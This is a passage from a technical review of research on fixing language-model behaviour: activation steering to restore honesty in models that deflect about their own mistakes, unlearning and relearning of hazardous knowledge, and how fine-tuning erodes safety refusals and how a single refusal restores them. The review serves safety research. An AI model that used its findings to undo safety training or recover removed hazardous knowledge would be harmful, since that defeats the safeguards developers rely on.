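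The single call had no correct run to copy, so the researchers transplanted activations at one layer from a related prompt in which the first operation still worked. They tested 30 cases on the three smaller models, where a case is one ordered pair of operations from one training run. Accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of these cases, but in neither of the two cases on a larger model.

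A gain of 10 points is a low threshold for calling a behaviour restored, and one of the 19 successes reached only 11.4% accuracy. In 12 of the 19, the answer to the source prompt determined the answer the researchers wanted. For example, the source answer might be the wanted string with every digit replaced by its complement, so the transplant would supply nearly the whole solution.

The researchers couldn't locate the fault from these successes because the best layer and position varied from case to case. When they kept to one location per model and used a simpler measure based on the first digit, the transplant beat every control in only 7 of 39 cases. Steering restored none, and removing the parts of the activations that best indicated the first operation changed nothing in 32 tests.

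Training was a more effective repair, but it could damage other behaviour. After the researchers trained one block on eight examples of a combination, median accuracy on the combination ranged from 4% to 52% across models and runs, while the block's accuracy on its original operation fell to between 1% and 23%. Including examples of the original operation in the training kept that accuracy at 89% or higher, but doubled the number of examples needed. With much more data, one repaired set of blocks reached 90.4% on the combinations used in training. On combinations whose first operation had been left out of the repair, it reached only 10.4%, compared with 5.7% for no repair.

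### Restoring honesty

The strongest evidence that steering can repair a trained model comes from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which Llama-3.3-70B had made a mistake and a user asked about it. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a classifier on the activations from the two versions to get an honesty direction and a boundary between honest and dishonest states.

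Their methods change only the tokens on the dishonest side. Let *ρ* be a token's position along the direction and *m* the boundary. If *ρ* is below *m*, the first method moves the token to a fixed position well inside the honest range. The second adds

2*α*(*m* − *ρ*)

to its position, where *α* is a chosen strength. A strength of 1 gives the mirror image across the boundary, and tokens further on the dishonest side always move further. Both methods leave tokens on the honest side alone, so the boundary does the job of deciding which cases need repair.

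On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it states elsewhere, the first method raised honesty from 53.6% to 81.2% and the second raised it to 75.5%. Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice to induce emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. This lowered honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised it to 79.4% or 74.6%, both higher than before the fine-tuning.

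Honesty steering repaired less than those figures suggest. The fine-tuning had raised the share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% with the first method and 20.8% with the second. The first method also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad exam, by about 16 points, because many tokens from ordinary questions fell on the dishonest side of the boundary. The second lowered it by about 3 points, so it looks like the better repair even though its honesty scores are lower.

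When Herbster and colleagues steered the two impostors in a game of deception, the other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the first method and to 80% with the second. They attribute this to honesty, but the first method also lowered the model's exam score by 16 points, so the impostors may also have just played worse. The 80% figure is therefore better evidence that honesty made the difference.

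### Why honesty was easier to restore than a right answer

Access to the right answer may be necessary for steering to correct a model's errors, but it isn't enough. Honesty steering worked where the model already had the truth available, since MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts what the model says elsewhere. But the overthinking errors in Liu's work also came from a model that usually got the question right, and steering couldn't fix them.

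A better explanation is that honesty, like refusal and abstention, calls for roughly the same change on every input, and the model can supply the details once steered that way. Maths and exam errors need a different correction each time, which a fixed vector can't provide. The triage task lies between the two. Every missed hazard needs a similar push towards raising the alarm, but benign messages shouldn't get one. This fits the partial success of strong steering on the triage task and makes the missing false-alarm counts more important.

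The honesty study also had advantages over the triage study. Herbster and colleagues used a model about ten times as large, compared matched versions of the same scenario, and searched 80 layers and several strengths for the best setting. The triage researchers compared different patients' messages and steered at a single layer. A fairer test would give one model the same clinical message twice, once with an instruction to be cautious and once with an instruction to be dismissive, derive a direction from the difference, and apply it only to tokens on the dismissive side. If this corrected most of the missed hazards without many false alarms, the earlier failures were probably due more to the steering method than to the difficulty of correcting natural errors.

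## Removing knowledge and relearning it

Developers use unlearning to remove knowledge that a trained model shouldn't have, such as personal data, copyrighted text or knowledge useful for cyberattacks, but brief further training can bring it back, which is called relearning. Correcting a model's errors is difficult partly because each question needs its own right answer. Unlearning looks easier because any output that doesn't reveal the removed knowledge seems good enough.

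The usual goal of unlearning is a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. This is stricter than stopping the model from outputting the knowledge, because the knowledge should no longer be in the model at all. Training a new language model for every deletion would cost far too much, so unlearning methods change the existing model instead. They use a forget set of material to remove and usually a retain set of material the model should still know. In small experiments, researchers can also train a model from scratch without the forget set and compare it with the unlearned one.

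### Two ways to unlearn

The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to make the answers in the forget set less probable, the opposite of what ordinary training does with its data. It has no natural stopping point, so it keeps changing the weights at full strength after an answer has become practically impossible, and it often wrecks the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a brake. For each answer in the forget set, let *r* be the probability the model now gives that answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over the forget set of

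(2/*β*) × log(1 + *r*ᵝ),

where *β* is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Reducing this loss lowers the log-probability of the answer with a strength of

2*r*ᵝ / (1 + *r*ᵝ).

At the start, *r* is 1, and the strength is also 1, as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the strength falls towards zero. Suppose that *β* is 0.1 and training has halved the probability of each token in a 33-token answer. The whole answer is then about 8.6 billion times less likely than before, and the strength has dropped to about 0.18. Researchers usually add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that the model keeps training on what it should know. The NPO term doesn't specify what the model should output instead of the forgotten answer.

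Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in the same year, leaves the answers alone and scrambles the activations that lead to them. The researcher picks a layer and a random direction *u* of length 1. Let *h* be the activation at that layer for some token in the model being changed, and *h*₀ the activation for the same token in the original model. The loss is

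average of ‖*h* − *cu*‖² on forget text + *α* × average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on retain text.

The first term pulls the activations for every token of the unwanted text towards the same meaningless vector, whose length is *c*. The second keeps the activations for other text close to their original values, and *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Training usually changes weights only in the chosen layer and a couple of layers before it. Later layers keep their old weights but receive meaningless activations when the text is about the unwanted subject.

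### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU is a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each author. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. Fine-tuning a fresh copy on only the remaining authors therefore gives the ideal result, a model that never learned about the others, and takes little compute.

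One TOFU score, extraction strength, is based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. A score near 1 means the model recites the answer when given almost none of it. A second score, utility, combines nine measures of what the model should still be able to do.

WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in areas including biology and cybersecurity, with four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives 25%, so unlearning should bring the score close to that while leaving scores on general exams such as MMLU unchanged.

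The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks set different tasks. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, adopt a distinction between "untraining", which removes the effect of particular training examples, and unlearning proper, which removes a concept or ability. They place TOFU closer to the first and WMDP in the second. The ideal result, a model that never learned the material, is also harder to specify for WMDP. A model that never saw TOFU's fictitious authors is easy to define and train, but the cybersecurity knowledge that WMDP tests is scattered across the training data, and a model could work some of it out from related subjects.

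### Knowledge that comes back

In a relearning test, researchers briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and then ask it about the forgotten material again. The training data may contain that material or only other text. Training only on other text is known as benign relearning, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes some early results. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made a model forget exam questions on business and found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning. The same year, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model forget a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, it reproduced the passage.

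In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tracked how knowledge returned over a longer period. They made a small Llama model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on the full set of questions, including the forgotten ones. They compared NPO and RMU with their own method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which needs no training. FRP identifies weights that matter much more for forget text than for retain text and sets 3% of the weights in the feed-forward blocks to zero. The table shows extraction strength after increasing numbers of epochs (passes through the data).

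| Epochs of fine-tuning | Never trained on these authors | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .060 | .035 | .085 | .062 |
| 1 | .068 | .461 | .137 | .120 |
| 3 | .097 | .792 | .255 | .203 |
| 5 | .126 | .936 | .404 | .318 |
| 10 | .365 | .999 | .820 | .752 |

Before fine-tuning, RMU seemed to have forgotten the most, scoring even lower than the model never trained on the authors. Yet one epoch of fine-tuning restored nearly half of the possible score. FRP resisted relearning longest, but its utility beforehand was only .405, compared with .581 for RMU and .593 for the model never trained on the authors. FRP kept some of its advantage when Chen and colleagues tuned both methods to similar utility, regaining roughly a fifth to a half as much as RMU.

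The unlearning from RMU was also easy to reverse on WMDP. RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, close to chance, and barely affected its MMLU score. Fine-tuning on retain data alone then raised the accuracy to 42.4%, recovering almost nine tenths of the loss.

### Similar form matters more than a shared topic

Hu and colleagues' results suggested that training a model on related text brings back knowledge that had been removed. A later benchmark, BLUR, seemed to confirm this, because closely related text brought back more than loosely related text did. But Yoon and colleagues point out that the sets of related text differed in size, so one epoch on a larger set involved more updates. When they gave every set the same number of updates and took the best result during training, most of the advantage of closely related text disappeared.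 On Harry Potter trivia, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about the characters.

They then used TOFU to separate topic from form. The model had to forget ten authors, and they tested whether it would again give an author's full name when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born. The other contained requests for the full names of different authors, in the same format as the test. The second set was about twice as similar to the test questions (0.45 against 0.23), by a measure based on how many single-character edits turn one sentence into another.

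The set with the same format restored more of the names under all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for instance, name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names within a few updates, while questions about the same authors restored none. Surprisingly, practising questions that ask for a name helped more than seeing the forgotten names themselves, which often appeared in the questions about the same authors.

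TOFU probably exaggerates the effect, because its questions follow rigid templates and natural text varies much more. The finding still suggests a remedy. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set into many different forms before unlearning, the model forgot faster and benign relearning restored less of the forgotten knowledge.

### How fast would a beginner learn it?

When the fine-tuning data include the forgotten material, some of the recovery is ordinary learning. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the model that had never been trained on that material also reached .365 after ten epochs. To support a claim that an unlearned model "remembers" the material, researchers therefore need to compare its recovery with how fast a model that never learned the material would learn it.

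Psychologists have long used the same idea to detect memories that people can't consciously recall. Savings are the share of the original learning effort that a learner is spared the second time:

savings = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn for the first time).

Researchers count the training steps each model needs to reach a chosen score. *Lost but not erased* (2026), which looks for traces of a forgotten language in speech models, checks accuracy every 100 steps and interpolates between the two nearest checks.

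Suppose a model that never saw the material needs 400 steps to reach 80% accuracy. If an unlearned model needs 60 steps, the savings are 1 − 60/400 = 85%, and it has evidently kept a lot that helps it relearn. An unlearned model that needs 380 steps has savings of 5% and has kept little that helps. One that needs 600 steps has savings of −50%, so unlearning has made the material harder to learn than it is for a model that never saw it.

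The control must also be a competent model. Suppose a network with random weights would need 20,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, because it would have to learn English first. Compared with that network, the model that needed 380 steps would have savings of 98%, but almost all of the savings would come from its general knowledge of English.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how large this mistake can be. They trained models on chess games but left the replies to check out of the training loss, so the models never practised getting a king out of attack. When Marosi and Antal put those replies back, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a new network needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up without the replies. The models learned the skill this quickly even though nobody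 had taught it to them before or removed it.

Much of the saving came from general knowledge of chess. Before the replies returned, the models already favoured legal escapes to some extent. Marosi and Antal tested this by scrambling the labels of the moves, which created an equally difficult rule that made no sense as chess. New networks learned the real and scrambled rules at about the same speed, but the models that knew chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled one. Image classifiers can also quickly learn a class they have never been trained on. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026), a classifier trained without one class of images could identify 58.7% of them after five examples.

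### Savings in language models

Chen and colleagues don't calculate savings, but their results allow a rough estimate. The never-trained model is a good control because it had learned the question format and the other 180 authors. It took ten epochs to reach .365. The RMU model passed that level within one epoch, so its savings were over 90%. NPO passed it between the third and fifth epochs, for savings of 50% to 70%, and FRP between the fifth and tenth, for savings of at most 50%. Drawing straight lines between the measurements gives savings of about 92% for RMU, 55% for NPO and 45% for FRP.

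These percentages depend on the target score, because the never-trained model learned slowly at first and much faster later. With a target of .126, which that model reached after five epochs, the same calculation gives about 96%, 84% and 77%. FRP then looks much less resistant, though the order of the methods stays the same.

In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) used a stricter control to test whether savings come from the fact itself. Zhou trained three versions of a model on made-up facts. The first learned the correct link between each subject and its answer. The second saw the same subjects and answers equally often but never learned the link. The third learned wrong answers to the same questions. All three then trained on about 3,000 new facts, and Zhou tested them partway through, when the first had lost most of its advantage.

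The version that had learned the correct link relearned it in fewer updates than the version trained only on its parts. The difference was about 18% of the updates needed to learn entirely new facts. Having learned a wrong answer gave no measurable advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. The model still retained some of the facts when relearning began, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for that.

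Zhou studied ordinary forgetting, in which new training displaces old facts and nobody tries to remove them. The savings are much smaller than with RMU, but the models, facts and measures all differ, so this is only weak evidence that ordinary forgetting erases more. Zhou also cites work by Lee and colleagues that comes closer to testing unlearning. They took a model that had once had an ability and trained it to behave like one that had never had it. The first model still regained the ability faster than the second learned it.

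### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

The ideal model is easier to obtain for small image networks. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, tested image-generating networks. Some had to forget the digit 1 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and others had to forget male faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Mandal and Gottwald then trained each network for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images and measured how much more often it generated the forgotten kind. They divided this increase by the corresponding increase for a network that had trained only on the retained images.

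On MNIST, the increase for each unlearned network was at most 0.315 times the retrained network's increase. On CelebA, it was 1.33 to 1.53 times the retrained network's increase for all four unlearned networks. Most of the methods were the same on both datasets, so the difference probably comes from the data or the networks. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 generated images, so small differences between methods mean little, but the difference between the two datasets is large.

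The MNIST result is a success in the sense that the digit did not readily return. But the ideal is to match the retrained network, and these networks learned the digit much more slowly than it did. The test can't show whether they lost their memory of the digit and gained an obstacle to learning it, or kept the memory behind a large obstacle. The only network that showed no recovery at all was the one on which Mandal and Gottwald had used plain gradient ascent, which had left it producing unrecognisable images.

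Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied networks that classify photographs into ten kinds. To measure how much retrained networks differ from one another, they trained ten networks on images that left out one kind. They compared activations just before the output using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same images. On images of the omitted kind, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84.

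None of the seven unlearning methods came close to that range. The best scored 0.63, hardly better than the original network, which had forgotten nothing and scored 0.58. SCRUB, a widely used method, looked successful judging by its outputs, with accuracy of zero on the forgotten kind and 99% on the rest, but it scored 0.52, further from the ideal than the original network.

Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned some of the networks on five of the forgotten images and counted the epochs until accuracy on that kind reached 90%:

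| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on the other kinds at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

From these numbers, the savings are 20% to 48% for SSD, which dampens the weights most important to the forgotten images, and 64% to 69% for POUR-D, which reshapes the activations. Three retrained networks never reached 90%, so the true savings may be somewhat higher. SCRUB's four or five epochs, the fewest of any method, aren't evidence of memory, because a network that gets all the other kinds of image wrong has probably just started giving one label to everything.

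How closely a network's activations match those of the retrained networks is a poor guide to how fast it relearns. POUR-D had the highest similarity to the retrained networks on the forgotten images but still relearned about three times as fast as they did. The Amnesiac method had the lowest similarity in the table, 0.09, and never recovered. A network can therefore differ from the retrained ones in ways that make relearning easier or harder, and the similarity score alone doesn't show which.

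### Collapse mistaken for resistance

A model that has lost the ability to do anything also fails to recover what it was meant to forget. Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same relearning test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters after 11 different attempts to remove its WMDP knowledge. The attempts fall into three groups:

| State of the model after unlearning | Attempts | Accuracy regained on forgotten questions |
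|---|---|---|
| Practically unchanged | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Changed but still working | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Collapsed | 3 | 0 to 1.2 points |

A ranking based only on how little accuracy the models regained would favour the three attempts that left the model unchanged and the three that ruined it. The unchanged models had nothing to regain because they still knew the answers. In the ruined models, perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text had risen by a factor of about 100 to 1,000. RMU would rank poorly because its model regained 27 points, but it was among the few attempts that had produced a working model with much accuracy to regain.

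To tell the groups apart, Ataee and Triantafillou measured how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight. For a set of texts, they squared the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, averaged the squares over the texts, and calculated how far the resulting list had moved from the original model's. After RMU, it had moved 7.1% on hazardous text, 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2% on Wikipedia. After gradient ascent, it had moved 4.2%, 6.9% and 15.3%, so the damage was greatest on Wikipedia, where there should have been none. However, a check of perplexity or general exam scores would usually be enough to detect collapse.

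Collapse depends on the run as well as the method. In this test, NPO was in the working group and had almost no effect on Wikipedia text. In one test on a different model, Chen and colleagues found that NPO lowered both the WMDP and MMLU scores to about 25%, the level of guessing. Fine-tuning then recovered nothing, and they excluded the result.

They also illustrated the opposite mistake by adding random noise to a model's feed-forward weights. Its accuracy on hazardous questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noise had removed almost none of that knowledge. After the relearning test, its accuracy was another 2.7 points lower, so judged by the recovery score alone, it was more resistant than FRP. A low recovery score is therefore evidence for a method only if the method had first removed the knowledge and left the model working on everything else.

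### What relearning speed says about stored knowledge

The clearest evidence that knowledge survived unlearning comes from retraining the model on data that don't contain the knowledge and finding that it returns. Nobody can guess a fictitious author's name from questions about other authors, so a model that never saw the name would score close to zero however long it trained on those questions. The name returned in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, so the information must still have been in the weights. This argument is weaker for subjects like cybersecurity, where other training can help a model work out an answer it never learned.

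Fast relearning from the forgotten material itself is less direct evidence. It shows that the model kept something useful, which could be the facts, familiarity with the names or skill in a neighbouring subject. In the TOFU experiment, the never-trained model could already use the format, so RMU's savings of over 90% probably come largely from the facts. But a model with savings of 45% could have kept weak traces of all the facts or strong traces of a few, so the figure doesn't measure the share of facts that survived.

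Slow relearning is weaker evidence than fast relearning, even when the model still works, because the fine-tuning may have been too weak to test anything. With the gentlest settings that Chen and colleagues tried, even the RMU model recovered almost no knowledge, but slightly stronger settings soon brought it back. Someone who ran only the gentle test would have concluded that RMU deletes knowledge. A slow result shows only that one kind of training needs at least that much effort, and another kind may need less.

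Relearning speed also leaves out the computation used for unlearning, which is needed to compare breaking with repairing. FRP selected its weights by running the original model on a few hundred text samples, without any training. Raising its extraction strength to .752 took ten epochs on 4,000 questions and answers. This repair took much less computation to make than to break, although it also reduced the model's utility by about a third. RMU's repair was undone within about an epoch. How easily unlearning can be undone therefore varies a lot between methods, even on the same model and data.

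Studies of dangerous knowledge usually lack the best control, a model that has had the same general training without the hazardous material. For TOFU, Chen and colleagues had a model never trained on the material to be forgotten, but for WMDP they had only the original model because no such control existed. Developers who filter hazardous material out before training could supply one. Without such a model, researchers can show that hazardous knowledge comes back quickly, but they can't tell how much of that speed comes from retained knowledge and how much from a capable model learning something new.

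## Safety training that is lost and restored

Unlearning targets particular knowledge, while most safety training targets behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and leaves most of the model's knowledge intact. Further fine-tuning can weaken this training even when nobody intends it to. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

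Some harmless examples weakened refusals much more than others. Bach and colleagues ranked the examples by the size of their gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how strongly training on an example changes the weights. Training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients raised attack success to 18.4% and 15.1%, while training on the 20% nearest the median raised it only to 5.8% and 4.9%. The examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, unlike the long answers the chat models usually gave. This suggests that a dataset can weaken refusals partly through its format.

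### The elasticity theory

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trace this fragility to the relative sizes of the datasets a model has learned from. Pretraining uses an enormous amount of general text, while alignment, the later training towards wanted behaviour, uses far less. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The larger dataset is the stiffer spring, so pulling on the pair mostly stretches the spring that represents the smaller dataset. They call this property elasticity.

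The theory treats a model as a program for compressing text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. Ordinary training lowers the average number of bits per token, so a model that predicts a dataset better also compresses it more.

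Let *k* be the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set. Ji and colleagues add a small third dataset as a disturbance and derive how the fit to the other two changes:

change in fit to alignment data ≈ constant × *k* × change in fit to pretraining data.

Suppose a model has learned from 1 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100 million tokens of alignment data, so *k* is 10,000. If the constant is 1, a disturbance that changes the pretraining fit by 0.00001 bits per token changes the alignment fit by 0.1 bits per token. But the constant may be much smaller than 1. The proof assumes that a few texts are very common and most are rare, following a Pareto distribution with shape parameter *α*, and the constant is roughly 1/*α*². With *α* = 10, the alignment fit would change only about 100 times as fast as the pretraining fit.

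### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes a model that learns all its datasets at once, as a single mixture. In practice, developers pretrain a model first, then align it, and someone else may fine-tune it later. The difference matters, as a simpler argument shows. (The argument is original to this reference.)

Let *N*₁ and *N*₂ be the sizes of the pretraining and alignment sets, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ the average number of bits per token that the model needs for each. Joint training minimises *N*₁*L*₁ + *N*₂*L*₂. At a minimum, a small change to the model leaves this total unchanged to a first approximation, so

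*N*₁ × change in *L*₁ + *N*₂ × change in *L*₂ ≈ 0,

and therefore

change in *L*₂ ≈ −*k* × change in *L*₁.

This gives the ratio of sizes without the Pareto assumption, but with a minus sign. A small disturbance that makes the model worse on alignment data must make it very slightly better on pretraining data, and vice versa. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, both fits change in the same direction, which they interpret as both getting worse. That can't happen to a jointly trained model at its minimum, at least while the disturbance is small. So the theory can explain why alignment is lost quickly when new training pulls a model back towards its pretraining data. But it gives no reason to expect every disturbance to weaken alignment, since one in the opposite direction would strengthen it just as quickly.

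Training in sequence changes the argument further. Suppose a developer finishes by training on the alignment data alone until *L*₂ stops falling. *L*₂ is then near its own minimum, so a small change to the weights barely affects it, and the size of the pretraining set no longer enters the calculation. How fast the model loses its alignment depends on how sharply *L*₂ rises around that minimum and on the direction of the new training. Dataset sizes may influence both, but the theorem doesn't show how. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that cost prevented them from testing elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment.

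### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues do train models in sequence in their experiments, so the results can support elasticity even if the theorem doesn't apply. The first experiment tests resistance, their term for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saving a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on text written by later ones, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy on an earlier copy's text gave a lower training loss than the reverse.

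The result is consistent, but some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also use different target texts. If earlier copies write more predictable text, any model would have a lower loss on it, even without a pull towards pretraining.

The second experiment is more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a wanted behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models that had received more of the wanted examples started the second stage with better scores but lost them faster. The decline then slowed, as if the models had come close to their original state. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, more capable models may also just learn faster from any new training data.

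Models trained on film reviews in the reverse order, with negative examples first and positive ones second, also rebounded from the negative training. Elasticity therefore predicts that a recent change will be easy to undo, including a harmful one.

Bach and colleagues offer some evidence that fine-tuning moves models back towards their pretrained state in particular. They compared the fine-tuned models' output probabilities with those of the pretrained and aligned versions. Llama ended up closer to the pretrained model after training on the examples with the largest gradients (a distance of 0.51) than after training on the median examples (0.68). This fits elasticity, but the examples with large gradients also moved Llama further from the aligned model (0.14 against 0.06), so its closeness to the pretrained model may be partly a side effect of the larger change.

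### A theory for training in sequence

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the updates that fine-tuning makes. Let *S* be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In their theory, each update changes *S* by an amount proportional to

*S*(1 − *S*) × (rebound + drive).

The drive comes from the new training data and the rebound from the model's current outputs. In a simplified case, where raising one token's score doesn't affect the others, the rebound is

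−*S* × *C*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *C*₋.

*C*₊ measures how concentrated the aligned answers are. It is 1 if they all use the same next token and 0.1 if they are spread evenly over ten tokens. *C*₋ is the same measure for answers that aren't aligned.

For a model with *S* = 0.9 and *C*₋ = 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 if the model always refuses in the same words (*C*₊ = 1), but only −0.08 if it spreads its refusals over ten openings (*C*₊ = 0.1). A habit with little variation should therefore be much easier to undo. The sign of the rebound reverses for a model that usually misbehaves, so the theory predicts that misalignment is also unstable.

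Huang and colleagues couldn't measure these forces directly in a large model, but they tested the theory's predictions. They used base models with only basic training in following instructions, so that earlier safety training wouldn't interfere. Models trained on safe answers lost their safety quickly when trained on unsafe ones, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. Models trained to misbehave recovered within a few steps of training on benign data. Safety also faded faster when the safe answers had followed a fixed template, even if the later training had nothing to do with safety.

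In a third stage, Huang and colleagues trained the models on their first dataset again. They started from copies whose scores were close to the original baseline, so that no copy had a visible advantage. Copies with more training in the first stage still relearned faster, and this held for both safe behaviour and misbehaviour. The result resembles the faster relearning seen after unlearning. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain the difference, because these copies had similar scores and the same pretraining.

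### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored models' safety training with a single example. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 95.5%. Ten passes over one example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines, then lowered the rate to 0%. The same procedure raised Mistral-7B's rate from 23.6% to 98.5% and then lowered it to 16.4%, so the repaired model refused more often than the original.

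The repair also worked after heavier damage. Training on 1,000 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to 99.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0. The repair still succeeded when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the same question that the repair used. It also worked after harmless fine-tuning. Training on dialogue summaries had raised Llama's rate to 30.9%, and the single refusal returned it to 0 without changing the model's score at summarising.

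To choose the example, Zhang and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions and paired each with a refusal written by a safe model. They searched for the example that, after fine-tuning, would minimise

distance from the original model on harmful requests + distance from the damaged model on ordinary tasks.

The first term is meant to restore the old refusals, and the second to preserve any useful skill the model learned from fine-tuning. The search therefore needs a copy of the model from before the damage, but only to choose the example.

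The choice of example mattered less than this procedure suggests. Harmful training had raised attack success in Llama-2-7B to 95.2%. Training on a refusal about malware lowered it to 16.4%, one about privacy to 1.2%, and general refusals to between 0 and 0.3%. The example selected from another dataset had a user asking for "something bad" and the assistant replying that it didn't understand. This isn't really a refusal, but training on it still returned attack success to 0 in both Llama models.

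A model that refused everything would also score 0, but it would fail the ordinary tasks. The repaired models did about as well on those tasks as they had before the repair. Zhang and colleagues didn't report a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. An overly cautious model would be most likely to refuse those requests.

### Why one example might be enough

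Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that all refusals push the weights in similar directions. For each weight matrix, the gradient from a safety example is also a matrix, which can be split into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. In the four models tested, the 20 largest patterns accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size, so the gradient is called low-rank. The patterns from single general refusals also overlapped with those from the whole set of safety examples, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap.

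Low rank is weak evidence on its own, because each token adds at most one pattern to a weight matrix's gradient. A 50-token example can't produce more than 50 patterns, whether it contains a refusal or any other text. The overlap is more informative, but the researchers don't report a figure for unrelated text. They also describe the main safety directions as nearly opposite to the harmful gradients, but don't report the angle.

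A more direct test changed the weights along the top patterns alone. About 20 patterns were enough to restore refusals, which makes it more plausible that a few shared directions are enough for the repair. Setting the strength of the change below 0.8 left attack success fairly high, while setting it above 1.2 made the model refuse benign requests.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how long the repair takes. The number of training steps grows in proportion to

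*r* × (*ℓ*/*μ*) × log(starting error / target error).

Here *r* is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly, *ℓ* limits how sharply it curves, and *μ* sets how steep the slope must be when the error is large. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which fits the finding that models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten passes. But the theorem covers only how quickly the model fits the repair example. It doesn't explain why learning to refuse one question about security makes the model refuse hundreds of others.

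### Whether the repair lasts

Zhang and colleagues varied the attack before the repair but didn't fine-tune the models again afterwards. The repair made with a single refusal might survive new harmful training, or a few harmless examples might undo it. Huang and colleagues' theory suggests the repair would be fragile, because one refusal in fixed wording is about as narrow as training data can be.

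*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes another repair, an edit to the weights that restored refusal in four damaged models under the standard training set-up. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edit worked less well after ordinary changes to how the harmful training was done, and it failed when the attack was adapted to it. Restoring refusals after one attack is therefore a poor guide to how a repair will do against others, though Zhang and colleagues' one-shot fine-tuning is a different method and wouldn't necessarily fail too.

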